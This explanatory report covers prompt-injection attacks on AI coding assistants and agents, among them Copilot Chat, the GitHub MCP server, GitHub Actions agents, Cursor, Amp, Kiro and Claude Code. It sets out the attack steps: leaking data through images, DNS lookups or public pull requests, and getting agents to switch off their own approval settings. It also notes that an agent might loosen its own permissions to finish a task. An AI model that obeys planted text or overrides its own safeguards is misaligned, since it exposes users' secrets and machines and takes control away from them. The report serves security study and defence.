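Choosing one of k prepared images can convey up to log₂ k bits, so even a choice between two images can leak information. With one image per character, a 40-character key takes 40 requests and a 10,000-character source file takes 10,000, so the method suits short secrets better than large amounts of code. Mayraz's demonstrations targeted small amounts of text. In one, he extracted the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private issue. In another, Copilot searched the victim's code for a key to Amazon's cloud services and leaked the result. The images were transparent and one pixel in size, so the victim wouldn't have seen them.

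The same principle works without images. Willison (2026) describes an attack on the web-fetching tool in Anthropic's Claude in which a site had a page for each letter, and the model spelled out details about its user by visiting those pages. Anthropic stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched.

Mayraz says GitHub fixed the flaw by turning off all image rendering in Copilot Chat. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, GitHub told him that it had disallowed the use of Camo to leak users' sensitive information. These descriptions are compatible, because a chat window that shows no images makes no requests to Camo. Turning images off is a blunt fix, but a list of trusted domains would not have been enough, because the images came through a domain that GitHub owned and trusted.

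### The score, the CVE number and the question of harm

Mayraz gives CamoLeak a CVSS score of 9.6 out of 10, which is in the critical range. He doesn't say that GitHub endorsed the score.

Some later articles give the flaw a CVE number. VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories* uses CVE-2025-59145. But MITRE's official record for that number, *color-name@2.0.1 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025), describes malicious code in an unrelated JavaScript package. Someone took over the package's publishing account on 8 September 2025, more than three weeks after GitHub had fixed CamoLeak. Neither Legit Security nor SecurityWeek gives CamoLeak a CVE number.

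VPNCentral's headline also misleads by suggesting that criminals used the flaw. The OECD's AI incident monitor, in its entry *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), likewise classes the flaw as an incident with "realized harm", on the grounds that it led to a leak of private code. But the leaks Mayraz documents were demonstrations, and he names no victims. Rehberger's attack and the one on Duo were also proofs of concept against products in use. None of the researchers reports theft by anyone else.

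### Obedience and rendering

In each demonstration, the user wanted help understanding some code, but the model obeyed text that had no authority to redirect it. If the model had ranked its sources correctly, it would have explained the code and leaked nothing. Model-level training should therefore help a good deal in these cases.

The exploits are weaker evidence of how well existing training works. Rehberger reported his attack two months before Wallace and colleagues published their work on the instruction hierarchy, which they tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo, not on the GPT-4 model in Copilot Chat. Training also can't help much if the product hides the source of the text from the model. Rehberger says only that the extension sent source code along with the user's question. If it put both in a single user message, a model that followed the role labels perfectly would have treated the planted comment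 as coming from the programmer.

Even a well-trained model will sometimes fail, and planted text can wait on a public page for many readers. If each reader's assistant obeys it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n assistants obeys is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At joaxcar's rough success rate of one in three, the chance that the attack works on at least one of ten readers is 98%. If training cut the rate to 1%, the chance would still be 63% for a hundred readers. These figures assume independent attempts, and real attempts aren't fully independent because the same model reads the same text each time. Still, a low success rate protects one user much better than it protects everyone who visits the page.

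Outside the model, the software loaded images without checking what their addresses, or the order of the requests, might reveal. The vendors reportedly fixed this part of the system. They could also have restricted the assistants' access to private material. Duo and the website version of Copilot could open private projects while answering a question about a public one. Confining them to the public project would have stopped Mayraz's thefts, but users could no longer have asked about anything outside it. It also wouldn't have stopped Rehberger's theft, because the chat history was already in the model's context.

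GitHub's current bug bounty rules make a similar division. A researcher gets no reward for showing only that planted text, visible or not, can influence Copilot's output, but may get one for showing that it exposes data from another project. In effect, GitHub treats the model's tendency to follow planted instructions as a known weakness and pays for reports of failures in the safeguards that should limit the damage.

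Mayraz also got both assistants to recommend malicious packages. Blocking images doesn't prevent this, because the programmer would install the package themselves. GitHub's rules also exclude such reports, on the ground that the programmer reviewed and accepted the suggestion.

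## How did a GitHub issue lead an agent to publish private repositories?

An agent that can write to GitHub can leak data by posting it directly, without using an image. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner (2025), of the security firm Invariant Labs, demonstrated this on 26 May 2025 in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which prompted Willison's comment of the same name. They planted an issue in a public repository, where a project keeps its files and their history. When the owner asked an agent to look at the issues, the agent published facts from the owner's private repositories.

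### The demonstration

The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository, a simple Pacman game, and several private ones containing personal projects and details about the account's supposed owner. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's general-purpose chat application, through GitHub's official MCP server. The server lets Claude Desktop do a coding assistant's work, such as reading code and issues and proposing changes.

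The attack then took four steps:

1. The attacker opened an issue in the public repository. It praised the project, complained that the author was too little known, and asked for a section about the author and the author's other repositories in the README.
2. The user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The model fetched the issues and went on to read the private repositories.
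4. It wrote what it had found into a new version of the README and opened a pull request in the public repository.

The pull request revealed information about the private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star, as well as the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The heise online article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that this text never reached the README itself, but that everyone can see a pull request in a public repository. Maintainers normally review a pull request before accepting it, which protects the project's code, but by then the private information is already public.

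The researchers ran this proof of concept on their own account, so no outside user lost anything. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say the problem affects any agent that uses GitHub's server, regardless of the model. Their experiments focused on Claude Desktop, so the wider claim rests mostly on how the server works.

### Why no tool was faulty

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner first call their finding a critical vulnerability in GitHub's MCP server. Later in the same post, they say that the server's code is not at fault and that GitHub can't solve the problem alone by patching the server. The later description is more accurate, and heise online also says that the attack used no bug in the server.

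The server works through the user's own account, which has permission to read issues in the public repository, read files in the private ones and open a pull request in the public one. GitHub was therefore right to allow each of these actions. The harm came from the order in which the agent combined them, which a permission check that considers one request at a time can't detect. Nothing in the pull request showed that its text came from a private repository, because the model had copied the text within its own context.

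The researchers call such a sequence a "toxic agent flow" and contrast it with tool poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the MCP tools themselves. Users can reduce the risk of tool poisoning by installing only servers they trust. That precaution wouldn't have helped here, since GitHub wrote the server and it worked as intended.

The attacker only had to write an issue, and never connected to the MCP server or impersonated anyone. Some criticism of MCP therefore doesn't apply to this case. heise online faults the protocol for putting session identifiers in web addresses and for giving poor guidance on authentication, which may be serious weaknesses, but the attack didn't rely on them.

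### One repository per session

To stop the leak, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner propose that an agent should work with only one repository in each session. Let r(c) be the repository that a tool call c names, including its owner. Software outside the model blocks a call cⱼ if the session already contains an earlier call cᵢ for which

r(cᵢ) ≠ r(cⱼ)

In the demonstration, the agent fetched issues from the Pacman repository and then read from a private one. The rule would have blocked that read. The model would still have obeyed the planted text, but the private files would never have entered its context, so it could not have included them in a pull request.

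The rule works well on GitHub because each repository is either public or private as a whole. Strangers can write issues in a public repository, where most of the content is already public, but they can't write in a private one, where the secrets are. An agent confined to one or the other therefore usually lacks one part of the lethal trifecta. There are exceptions, such as a public project's unpublished security reports.

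The rule would also need to handle calls that name no repository. For example, it would need to block searches across the whole account, which could return the names of private projects. It would also need to cover any other private source the agent can reach. If the user has connected Slack as well as GitHub, an agent could stay inside one repository and still publish a private Slack chat in it.

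### Did the user grant too much access?

One commenter on Hacker News, a programming forum, objected that the attack depended on a dangerously broad access token, the credential that lets software act on an account. GitHub offers fine-grained tokens that work only for chosen repositories, and the commenter argued that the attack would have failed with a token limited to the public repository.

Limiting an agent's token to one repository is good advice for anyone whose work fits inside one repository. But suppose a programmer maintains a public code library and a private application that uses it. A stranger reports a bug in the library, and the programmer asks the agent whether the bug affects the application. The agent has to read both the stranger's report and the private code to answer, so no token can allow the task while keeping them separate.

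Other limits have costs of their own:

| Limit | Where it stops this attack | Work it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Token for the public repository only | The agent can't read the private repositories | Anything that also needs private code |
| One repository per session | The agent can't move on to a private repository | Tasks that span repositories |
| Read-only access | The agent can't open the pull request | Letting the agent submit changes |
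| Text from trusted contributors only | The planted issue never reaches the model | Handling bug reports from strangers |

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner accept that tokens give some protection but consider them too rigid. A token fixes the choice of repository in advance, so a programmer who works on ten projects needs ten tokens or has to keep editing one. Under their session rule, the agent can work on any of the ten, one at a time. Neither approach allows the task involving both the library and the application.

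Read-only access protects less than the table may suggest. It stops the agent from leaking data through GitHub, but not through other routes, such as images in its reply.

GitHub has since built the last limit in the table into its MCP server. In December 2025, it introduced Lockdown mode, an optional setting that hides text in public repositories from the agent if the person who wrote it lacks permission to change the code (GitHub, 2025). This would have blocked the planted issue. But GitHub says projects may need to turn the mode off for work such as issue triage, planning and spam detection. The user in the demonstration wanted help with a public project's open issues, and in many projects outsiders write most of those.

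Two defences that are on by default would have helped less. The December release also strips hidden text from issues and pull requests, but the text of the planted issue was visible. Since August 2025, GitHub's hosted version of the server has checked tool calls to public repositories for exposed secrets and blocked any it detects, unless the user chooses to proceed (GitHub, 2025). This can catch a login key, which usually has a recognisable format, but a sentence about somebody's salary has no such format.

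By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so someone who read every request could have refused when the agent tried to access a private repository. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, though they give no figure. heise online wrote that the attack assumes a certain recklessness, but that this isn't far-fetched because people use agents to avoid tedious work.

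The objection is therefore right that the user could have prevented the leak, but it is less convincing as a reason to think the risk is small. Much of such an agent's usefulness comes from having broad access and interrupting the user rarely, so many people will choose to run it that way.

### Invariant's case against relying on alignment

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner also argue that training a model to be safe is not enough. A fairly simple injection worked on Claude 4 Opus, which they describe as a recent and highly aligned model. They add that security depends on where someone uses the agent. Copying text from a private repository to a public one may be a leak at one company and a routine software release at another. General training can't anticipate every organisation's rules, so they want limits in the surrounding system to complement it.

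The demonstration gives little support to the argument about training. It shows that the attack can work, but the researchers don't report a success rate or how many times they tried. A single successful attempt would give a standard 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the true rate. The researchers also don't compare Claude 4 Opus with a model that had less safety training, so we can't tell how much the training helped.

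The point about context is stronger because it doesn't depend on a success rate, but the demonstration is a poor example of it. The user had only asked the model to look at some issues, and a model doesn't need to know an organisation's rules to see that this doesn't include publishing the owner's salary. A model that ranked its sources correctly would have described the strange request without acting on it.

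The example would have been better if the user had asked the agent to resolve the issues, since adding a few words about the author to a README could be reasonable. The model would then have had to determine which facts the owner was happy to make public.

Invariant had a commercial interest in this argument. It sold Guardrails, a product that enforces rules on agents, and wrote the one-repository rule as an example for it. The post also claims that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss the attack, but it deserves some caution here because it doesn't name any detectors or give results. Anyone can check the rule without trusting Invariant by following the calls and seeing where it would block them.

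### Agents that nobody has to ask

In Invariant's demonstration, the attack began only when the user asked the agent about the issues. Many projects have removed this step by running agents in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. Maintainers write a workflow, a configuration file that starts a job when something happens, such as a new issue. The job runs on a temporary machine called a runner, which often holds credentials for changing the repository or using paid services. If the workflow responds to anyone, a stranger can open an issue that starts the agent and supplies its input, with nobody there to confirm the tool calls.

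Rein Daelman of Aikido Security described several such workflows in December 2025. The main example in his *PromptPwnd* is Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Google used a Gemini model to sort new issues in the repository. The agent could edit issues and had access to credentials for Gemini, Google Cloud and GitHub. Daelman tested the attack on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, where a planted issue made the agent write the Gemini and GitHub credentials into the issue's text. Google fixed the flaw within four days of his report.

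Limiting the agent to one repository per session would not have protected Google, because the secrets were on the runner and the agent did not need to access another repository to get them. The instruction hierarchy would also have been of limited use, because the workflow copied each issue's title and text into the prompt with no role label to distinguish them from Google's text.

Keeping outside text out of the prompt doesn't prevent the attack either, because the agent can still fetch that text itself. Daelman also tested Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the company's coding agent inside a workflow. By default, only people with write access to the repository can trigger it. When a project turned this restriction off, he found it "almost always possible" to leak a powerful GitHub token, even if Claude had fetched the planted text with its own tools. He doesn't say how many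 trials he ran.

Aikido says at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected but doesn't name them. It also says only some of the workflows have a confirmed path to an exploit, so the figure is not a count of thefts.

Microsoft (2026) disclosed a different flaw in the Claude Code action on 5 June. Anthropic had confined the agent's shell commands to a sandbox with the credentials removed, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox. In a laboratory test, planted text led the agent to open a system file containing the project's Anthropic key. The model's training to withhold credentials didn't prevent the leak, and GitHub's scanner didn't recognise the key because the agent had altered it. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked the tool from reading some sensitive system files on 5 May.

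Unlike in Invariant's case, the fault here was in a tool, so the vendor could patch it, but the model is still as likely as before to follow instructions in an issue. Microsoft therefore advises projects never to let one workflow combine untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. This combination is close to Willison's trifecta.

Microsoft began this work after seeing people try injections in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one attempt, someone used an issue to get an agent to add hidden malicious code to a documentation page. If anyone had accepted the change, the code could have stolen visitors' login sessions. The target was a copy of a large open-source project, and Microsoft believes the person was testing what worked before reporting or using it. Microsoft doesn't identify any victims.

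### The same leak a year later

In July 2026, Sasi Levi of Noma Security reported a leak that closely resembled Invariant's. The leak involved GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets teams describe automated jobs in plain language and have an agent carry them out. Levi explains in *GitLost* that the workflow responded when someone assigned an issue. It could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones, and post comments.

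The planted issue looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent fetched the README of a private repository and posted it as a public comment. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), Noma used its own repositories. The model, running in GitHub Copilot, refused the instruction when it appeared alone but complied after a small change of wording.

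GitHub had anticipated prompt injection when it designed the product. It advises teams to grant as little access as possible, and the product sends the agent's writes through separate jobs that allow only certain kinds of output. Comments were permitted, so this control didn't stop the agent from posting private text in one. The leak also depended on excessive access, because the workflow could read private repositories while answering public issues. Teams can restrict a workflow to named repositories, which would have prevented the leak.

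Noma didn't expect a fix in code and proposed a warning in the documentation instead. The Next Web reported in July, in *‘GitLost’*, that GitHub had not added one. The security company Kiteworks later wrote, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, that GitHub had updated its documentation and that Noma still considered the design flaw unresolved.

A more general fix would track where the agent's information came from. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from the company's research group, describes a method that gives data and agents secrecy labels, which are sets of tags. To read a private repository, an agent must carry that repository's tag. If A is the agent's set of tags and D is the set belonging to the place where it wants to write, the software allows the write only if

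A ⊆ D

An agent allowed to read one private repository has that repository's tag in A. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so D is empty and the software would block the comment. This check would stop both Levi's leak and Invariant's. Unlike the one-repository rule, it would still let an agent read a public bug report and then work on private code.

GitHub Next says that Agentic Workflows tracks these labels but doesn't yet enforce them, and that its existing filters can't prevent leaks between repositories. Enforcing the rule as stated would prevent an agent with access to private code from replying to a public issue, even if its reply revealed nothing private.

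## How did injected text get assistants to run commands nobody had approved?

In August 2025 several researchers published a more serious kind of attack, in which planted text made an assistant run programs on the programmer's computer. Security notices call this remote code execution. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) explains that "remote" refers to the attacker's location, while the code runs on the victim's machine. A coding assistant usually has the same privileges as its user, so these programs can read private files and passwords, install other software or alter other projects.

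Coding assistants were supposed to show a confirmation dialog and get the programmer's approval before running a command. Some attacks got around this by having the assistant change the settings that determine when approval is required. Others used actions that had never required approval.

### Settings the assistant could edit

VS Code's agent mode let Copilot edit files without asking first, because a dialog for every edit would have made it very slow to use. The user saw each change afterwards and could click "keep" or "undo". But the editor had already saved the change to disk, so "keep" did nothing, as GitHub acknowledged. GitHub says this was deliberate, because the agent builds up changes to several files step by step.

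Reviewing a source code change after it reaches the disk is usually good enough, because the programmer can undo it before anybody runs the program. But a change to a configuration file can take effect much sooner. VS Code reloads some of its settings whenever the file changes, so an edit may already be active by the time the user sees it.

Several assistants stored their permissions in files of this kind. One line could turn on an auto-approve setting or add a command to the list of those that run without approval. Other entries listed the user's MCP servers. An MCP server is often a program on the user's machine, in which case its entry includes the command that starts it, and whoever writes the entry chooses that command. An agent that could edit these files without approval could therefore do almost anything else without it.

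### Copilot turns off its own confirmations

Johann Rehberger, who had reported the image leak in Copilot Chat the year before, found this problem in Copilot's agent mode. Rehberger's August 2025 post on GitHub Copilot describes the attack:

1. The attacker plants an instruction in something Copilot will read, such as a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue. Rehberger used a source file because that was easiest to test.
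2. The programmer asks Copilot about the file.
3. Copilot adds a line to the project's settings file that turns on the auto-approve setting. If there is no settings file, Copilot creates one.
4. VS Code applies the new setting immediately, and Copilot runs the attacker's command without asking.

The setting was experimental, but ordinary copies of VS Code included it on Windows, macOS and Linux. It removed every confirmation, including those for web browsing. Rehberger's command opened the calculator, a common, harmless way to show that an attacker could have run something worse. He also got Copilot to download malware and connect the machine to a server that could control it remotely. A version with instructions written in invisible characters worked several times but was much less reliable, because models often refused it and VS Code usually flagged the characters.

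Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft, which owns GitHub, on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced the attack, told him some weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, and promised a patch by August. On 12 August it published the flaw as CVE-2025-53773, with a CVSS score of 7.8 (high). In its notice, Microsoft credited Rehberger, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security, and Ari Marzuk. Rehberger says that Vervier had also reported the flaw and that Marzuk seems to have found it in parallel.

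Vervier's firm put its instruction in a project's README and asked Copilot to review the code. Persistent Security's *Part III* says the attack worked with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini and other models, but gives no success rates. It also calls the flaw "wormable", meaning that an attack could spread by itself. Planted text can include an instruction to copy it into other files, where other programmers' assistants may read it. In one of the firm's videos, a demonstration controlled by the researchers, the text spreads one step, from a component into the main project that contains it. Neither Rehberger nor Persistent Security reports an outbreak.

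Microsoft's notice says nobody had exploited the flaw. GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation on 13 August. Both assessments date from around the day of publication, so they are poor evidence about whether anyone exploited the flaw later. The same entry includes an automated statistical forecast from June 2026 that gives a 12% probability of exploitation, higher than for about 94% of scored flaws. The forecast doesn't mean that anyone had observed an attack.

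### Why the official record names a different editor

Microsoft's notice lists only one affected product, Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14, and gives 17.14.12 as the fixed version. Rehberger and Persistent Security both demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a separate product that the notice doesn't mention.

According to Persistent Security, the flaw existed in both editors, and the patch Microsoft released under this CVE number on its monthly patch day was for Visual Studio. The notice therefore probably lists the product that the patch repaired rather than every product with the flaw. Microsoft doesn't explain why it left out VS Code. A programmer who looked up the number to check whether VS Code had been vulnerable would get the wrong answer.

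The date of VS Code's own fix is harder to establish. Rehberger wrote that the August patch-day release had solved the problem. Later that month, GitHub wrote that the agent could no longer edit files outside the workspace (the project folder open in the editor). That restriction wouldn't have stopped Rehberger's attack, because his settings file was inside the workspace. GitHub said that VS Code would soon ask for confirmation before edits to sensitive files, and that the preview edition already did.

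The confirmation reached ordinary users on 11 September, in the release described in VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). The agent now asks before editing common system folders, files whose names begin with a dot, and anything outside the workspace. VS Code may have shipped a narrower fix in August, but none of these accounts describes one.

The September release also renamed the auto-approve setting and deliberately didn't carry over old values, so anyone who wanted to keep using it had to turn it on again. The VS Code team said that people had been enabling it without thinking enough about the consequences, and that some had wrongly believed they needed it to auto-approve terminal commands. A warning now appears the first time the setting would take effect, which gives the user a second chance to notice if an agent has turned it on. The setting is still available, according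 to VS Code's 2026 documentation, *Manage approvals and permissions*.

Persistent Security also reported the problem to GitLab in June 2025. Persistent Security says GitLab patched it before opening its Duo Agent Platform to the public. If so, GitLab's ordinary users were probably never exposed.

### CurXecute: a Slack message starts a program

*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes a similar attack on Cursor, an AI code editor. Abu's employer, Aim Labs, named the flaw CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135).

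In the demonstration, a user had connected Cursor to Slack through an MCP server. The attacker posted a message in a public channel, and the user asked Cursor to summarise their Slack messages. The planted message caused the model to "improve" Cursor's MCP configuration by adding another server. Cursor presented the edit as a suggestion, but it started any newly listed server without asking. The attacker's command therefore ran as soon as the edit was written to disk, before the user could reject the change. Abu's command only created an empty file.

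A public Slack channel is open to members of its workspace, so an outsider would first have to join the workspace, which may be difficult at a company and easy in an open community. Abu says the same attack could come through any MCP server that brings in outside text, including issue trackers, support inboxes and search engines.

Aim reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a patch the next day. Users received it in version 1.3, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 29 July, and Aim published its account on 1 August. A copy of Abu's report on Cato Networks' website is dated 8 January 2025, but it describes events in July, so someone probably swapped the day and the month.

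The official record, MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), describes a narrower flaw. According to the record, Cursor already required approval to edit an existing file whose name began with a dot, but not to create one. The attack therefore worked only in a project with no MCP configuration file. Abu describes an edit to a file in the user's home folder and says it took effect before any approval. The two accounts may concern different files. They also differ on which version fixed the flaw. The record gives 1.3.9, which is the safer minimum.

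If the record is right, Cursor's developers had recognised that these files needed protection but had covered only one of the two ways to write them. Cursor loads a configuration file whether it is new or old, so either kind works for an attacker.

The record gives CurXecute a score of 8.6, compared with 7.8 for the Copilot flaw. The attacks are very similar, but the people scoring them answered the CVSS questions differently:

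| CVSS question | Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| How does the attacker reach the flaw? | Locally | Over a network |
| How complex is the attack? | Low | High |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None | Low |
| Does a user have to do something? | Yes | No |
| Does the damage extend beyond the flawed component? | No | Yes |

Both demonstrations required the user to ask the assistant a question, and in both products a stranger could plant the text remotely. The scores therefore differ more because of how the flaws were scored than because one was worse.

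The security company Tenable says nobody exploited CurXecute before its disclosure, citing Aim's private report of the flaw to Cursor. Private reporting makes earlier attacks less likely, but somebody else could have found the flaw first. Aim's demonstration was a proof of concept, and Abu names no victims.

### The same flaw elsewhere in VS Code, and in Amp and Kiro

GitHub's tester, whom The Stack names as Michael Stepankin, found another version in VS Code. He planted an issue that led Copilot to change the command that starts GitHub's MCP server. VS Code reloaded its settings, and the calculator opened before he could respond or review the edit. His test issue contains dates in late May 2025, a month before Rehberger's report, which may be why Microsoft told Rehberger it was already tracking the problem.

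The rule against editing files outside the workspace would have stopped Stepankin, because he changed the user's general settings file, which is outside the project. Stopping Rehberger's version required the confirmation for sensitive files, which was added later. GitHub considers this kind of attack easier to notice than a silent data leak because the edit appears on the screen, but the user notices it only after the command has run.

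Rehberger found the same weakness in Amp, a coding agent made by Sourcegraph. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes how planted text could make Amp either add commands to its list of approved ones or add a malicious MCP server that started immediately. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within a few days of his report in July 2025. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* dates the public disclosure to 5 August.

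Amp kept its permissions in the user's settings, outside the project folder. This gave no protection, because Amp could write outside the project without approval. The location is normally a good precaution because most agents can write only inside the project.

Kiro, an editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS), stored its permissions inside the project instead. Rehberger tested it on its release day, 15 July 2025, and found the same two routes. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* recommends that Kiro get approval before writing files and that AWS move sensitive permissions into the user's profile. Moving them would help only if Kiro, unlike Amp, couldn't write to the profile.

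AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.1.42. It issued no CVE number but later described the problem in bulletin AWS-2025-019, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro*, published on 7 October 2025. According to the bulletin, the new version came out on 1 August, and Kiro now asks for confirmation before these actions in Supervised mode. AWS doesn't promise the same confirmation there for Autopilot mode, which the flaw also affected.

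AWS also says an attacker would need "local system access" to plant the instruction. Rehberger says control over data Kiro reads would be enough. His account is more convincing because his test instruction was in a source file, and programmers routinely download source files written by strangers. Intezer (2026) has since reported another way to bypass Kiro's approvals, also through its MCP configuration.

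### What a confirmation dialog needs in order to work

Every dialog depends on a rule that tells the software when to show it. Write sₜ for all the settings in force just before the agent's tool call number *t*, including the permissions and anything that can start a program. The dialogs can protect the user only if the following holds for every call:

if the software runs call *t* without asking, then sₜ₊₁ = sₜ

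Suppose the user begins with settings s₁. Calls that run without asking the user leave the settings at s₁, no matter how many run, so the settings can change only when the user approves a change.

Requiring approval for dangerous actions fails if an action that needs no approval can turn the requirement off. Copilot asked for approval before running a command, which is plainly dangerous, but not before editing a text file, and one of those files controlled the approval setting. Injected text could therefore get Copilot to edit that file and then run commands without approval. A clearer or more alarming dialog wouldn't have helped, since it never appeared.

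Approval also has to come before the write. A dialog that appears afterwards is too late, even if the user reads it carefully and chooses correctly, because the software has already acted on the new settings.

In practice, it is hard to decide which files count as settings. When Microsoft asked Rehberger for more information, he found that Copilot could also write the file that defines a project's automated tasks. Programmers often use several agents in one project, so he warned that one agent could change another's approved commands or MCP servers. A vendor may protect its own agent's configuration files but overlook those of other agents.

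VS Code's confirmation for all files beginning with a dot covers many of these cases, since such files and folders are usually named that way. But no list can cover everything that might run. An agent can put a malicious line in an ordinary test or build script, and the programmer may later run the script without having read the change or knowing what the script now does.

Even a user who reads every dialog is vulnerable if an approval stays valid after the approved item has changed. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* describes such a flaw, CVE-2025-54136. Without using prompt injection, someone with write access to a shared project could replace an MCP configuration that the user had already approved, and Cursor would run the malicious version without a new warning.

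A sandbox limits the damage whatever these settings are. GitHub recommends running the agent in a container or on a separate virtual machine. An injected instruction might still turn off every confirmation, but the commands would run there and not on the programmer's computer. The project's code and any passwords the programmer had copied into the sandbox would still be at risk. VS Code also has a restricted mode for projects the user doesn't trust, and this mode disables the Copilot chat extension.

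### Actions that never required approval

Sometimes an attacker doesn't have to change any settings, because the vendor has already judged certain commands safe to run without asking the user. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) describes attacks on three agent platforms that approved commands this way, which the security firm couldn't name. The researchers could make an approved command run code of their choice by changing its arguments, which are the options and values that follow its name.

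Approving commands by name wrongly assumes that the name shows what a command will do. Many tools that people use to read or search files can also write files or start other programs when given the right options. A person who knows such a tool mainly for searching will consider it harmless, and software that relies on a list of approved names will treat it as harmless too.

Anthropic's Claude Code approved several supposedly read-only commands by default. Because some arguments could make these commands dangerous, it used a blocklist to reject arguments containing certain patterns. Such a blocklist fails if it misses even one dangerous pattern. Flatt Security's *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* reports multiple flaws in the blocklist that allowed arbitrary commands to run without approval. Anthropic fixed the flaws, which share the number CVE-2025-66032, in version 1.0.93.

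Cursor had a similar problem in Auto-Run mode, which runs commands without asking. Users could list commands that still required permission. SecurityWeek reports that the security firm Backslash found at least four ways around this list, and that another firm, HiddenLayer, showed an attack through text hidden in a project's README. Cursor addressed the problem in version 1.3.

While Claude Code was still a research preview, a researcher at Cymulate found two other serious flaws. One let the agent get outside the folder it was restricted to, and the other let it run unauthorised commands. Anthropic fixed both quickly.

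Commands that only check a network connection can also leak data. To find a website's numerical address, a computer sends the site's name to the internet's directory system. That query can reach a server belonging to the name's owner, so an attacker who owns the name can collect stolen text placed inside it. According to daily.dev's summary of a post by Rehberger, Claude Code could leak passwords for online services this way because it could run these commands without approval. Anthropic removed them from the list of pre-approved commands.

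Rehberger found both problems in Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* says the VS Code extension had more than a million downloads and could be made to run any command on the user's machine. AWS's bulletin says that commands for searching files and printing text could run without confirmation. AWS began requiring confirmation for them on 17 July 2025, in version 1.22.0 of the software behind its extensions, and for the network commands on 29 July, in version 1.24.0.

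AWS did not give the command-running flaw a CVE number, although the Copilot flaw had one and Rehberger considered the impact of the two flaws the same. AWS published its bulletin more than two months after the last fix it describes.

Stepankin's other findings involved web pages. VS Code asked before the agent fetched a page, unless the site was on a list of trusted domains. But it compared the address with a text pattern and didn't properly work out which site the address named, so an attacker could get an untrusted address accepted by including a trusted name in the wrong part of it. Stepankin planted an issue that made GPT-4o read his GitHub access token from a local file and send it to an outside server, without VS Code asking for confirmation.

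He then found a second route through VS Code's simple built-in browser. It was for testing websites on the programmer's own machine, but it also opened outside sites, and the agent could use it without approval. VS Code now requires approval before either tool opens a new address.

According to a VS Code advisory, the first flaw came from reusing the editor's list of trusted domains. The editor had used the list to decide whether to warn people before opening a link in their browser, and the chat feature also used it to decide what the agent could fetch. A person can usually open a GitHub page safely, but an agent that reads the same page may follow a stranger's instructions in it.

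Besides fixing the faulty comparison, VS Code therefore stopped using the trusted list in chat from version 1.100.1. Instead, it asked the user to approve each address once per session, whatever the domain, unless they had accepted the risk of approving fetches automatically. It also stopped loading remote images in chat, which closed a route that earlier attacks had used.

### The model's mistake and the software's mistake

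The models in these demonstrations followed text that they should have ranked lower. Users had asked them to summarize Slack messages, explain a file or review code, and none of these requests authorized a stranger to change settings or send out a token. A README can have some authority under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, but a request to review code hardly covers turning off the user's safeguards.

Correct ranking would have prevented the harm in these examples. It would help less if the user had asked the agent to set up the project as its README described, because adding an MCP server could then be part of the task.

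An agent might also loosen its own permissions when no attacker is involved. Rehberger suggests it could do this by mistake, because of a hidden flaw in the model, or as a means of finishing a task. For example, if an agent repairing a failing build has to keep stopping for approval, turning on the auto-approve setting would help it finish. Training a model to rank outside text below the user's request doesn't address this, since the only instruction came from the user. A software rule that stops the agent from editing its permissions works whether or not there is an attacker.

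A single mistake by the model also matters more when it changes a setting. The new permissions stay on disk after the conversation ends, so commands may run without approval in later sessions that contain no planted text. In Cursor's case, the model had to follow the injected instruction only once, because the editor then started the program. VS Code sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. GitHub says this makes answers more consistent, which is useful for programming, but also makes injections more reliable.

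The external controls failed in two ways. Copilot, Cursor, Amp and Kiro let the agent change the settings files behind their confirmations. Those files needed a control of their own, which would inconvenience users very little because an agent seldom has a good reason to edit its own permissions. Amazon Q, Claude Code and VS Code's web tools ran some actions without confirmation, and those actions could do more than the designers expected. Requiring confirmation for them would interrupt users more, because agents search files and fetch pages constantly, and some users would get used to clicking yes. A sandbox with no access to secrets and a restricted network connection would probably protect people better than more confirmation dialogs.

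## What if the malicious text comes from a source the assistant is meant to obey?

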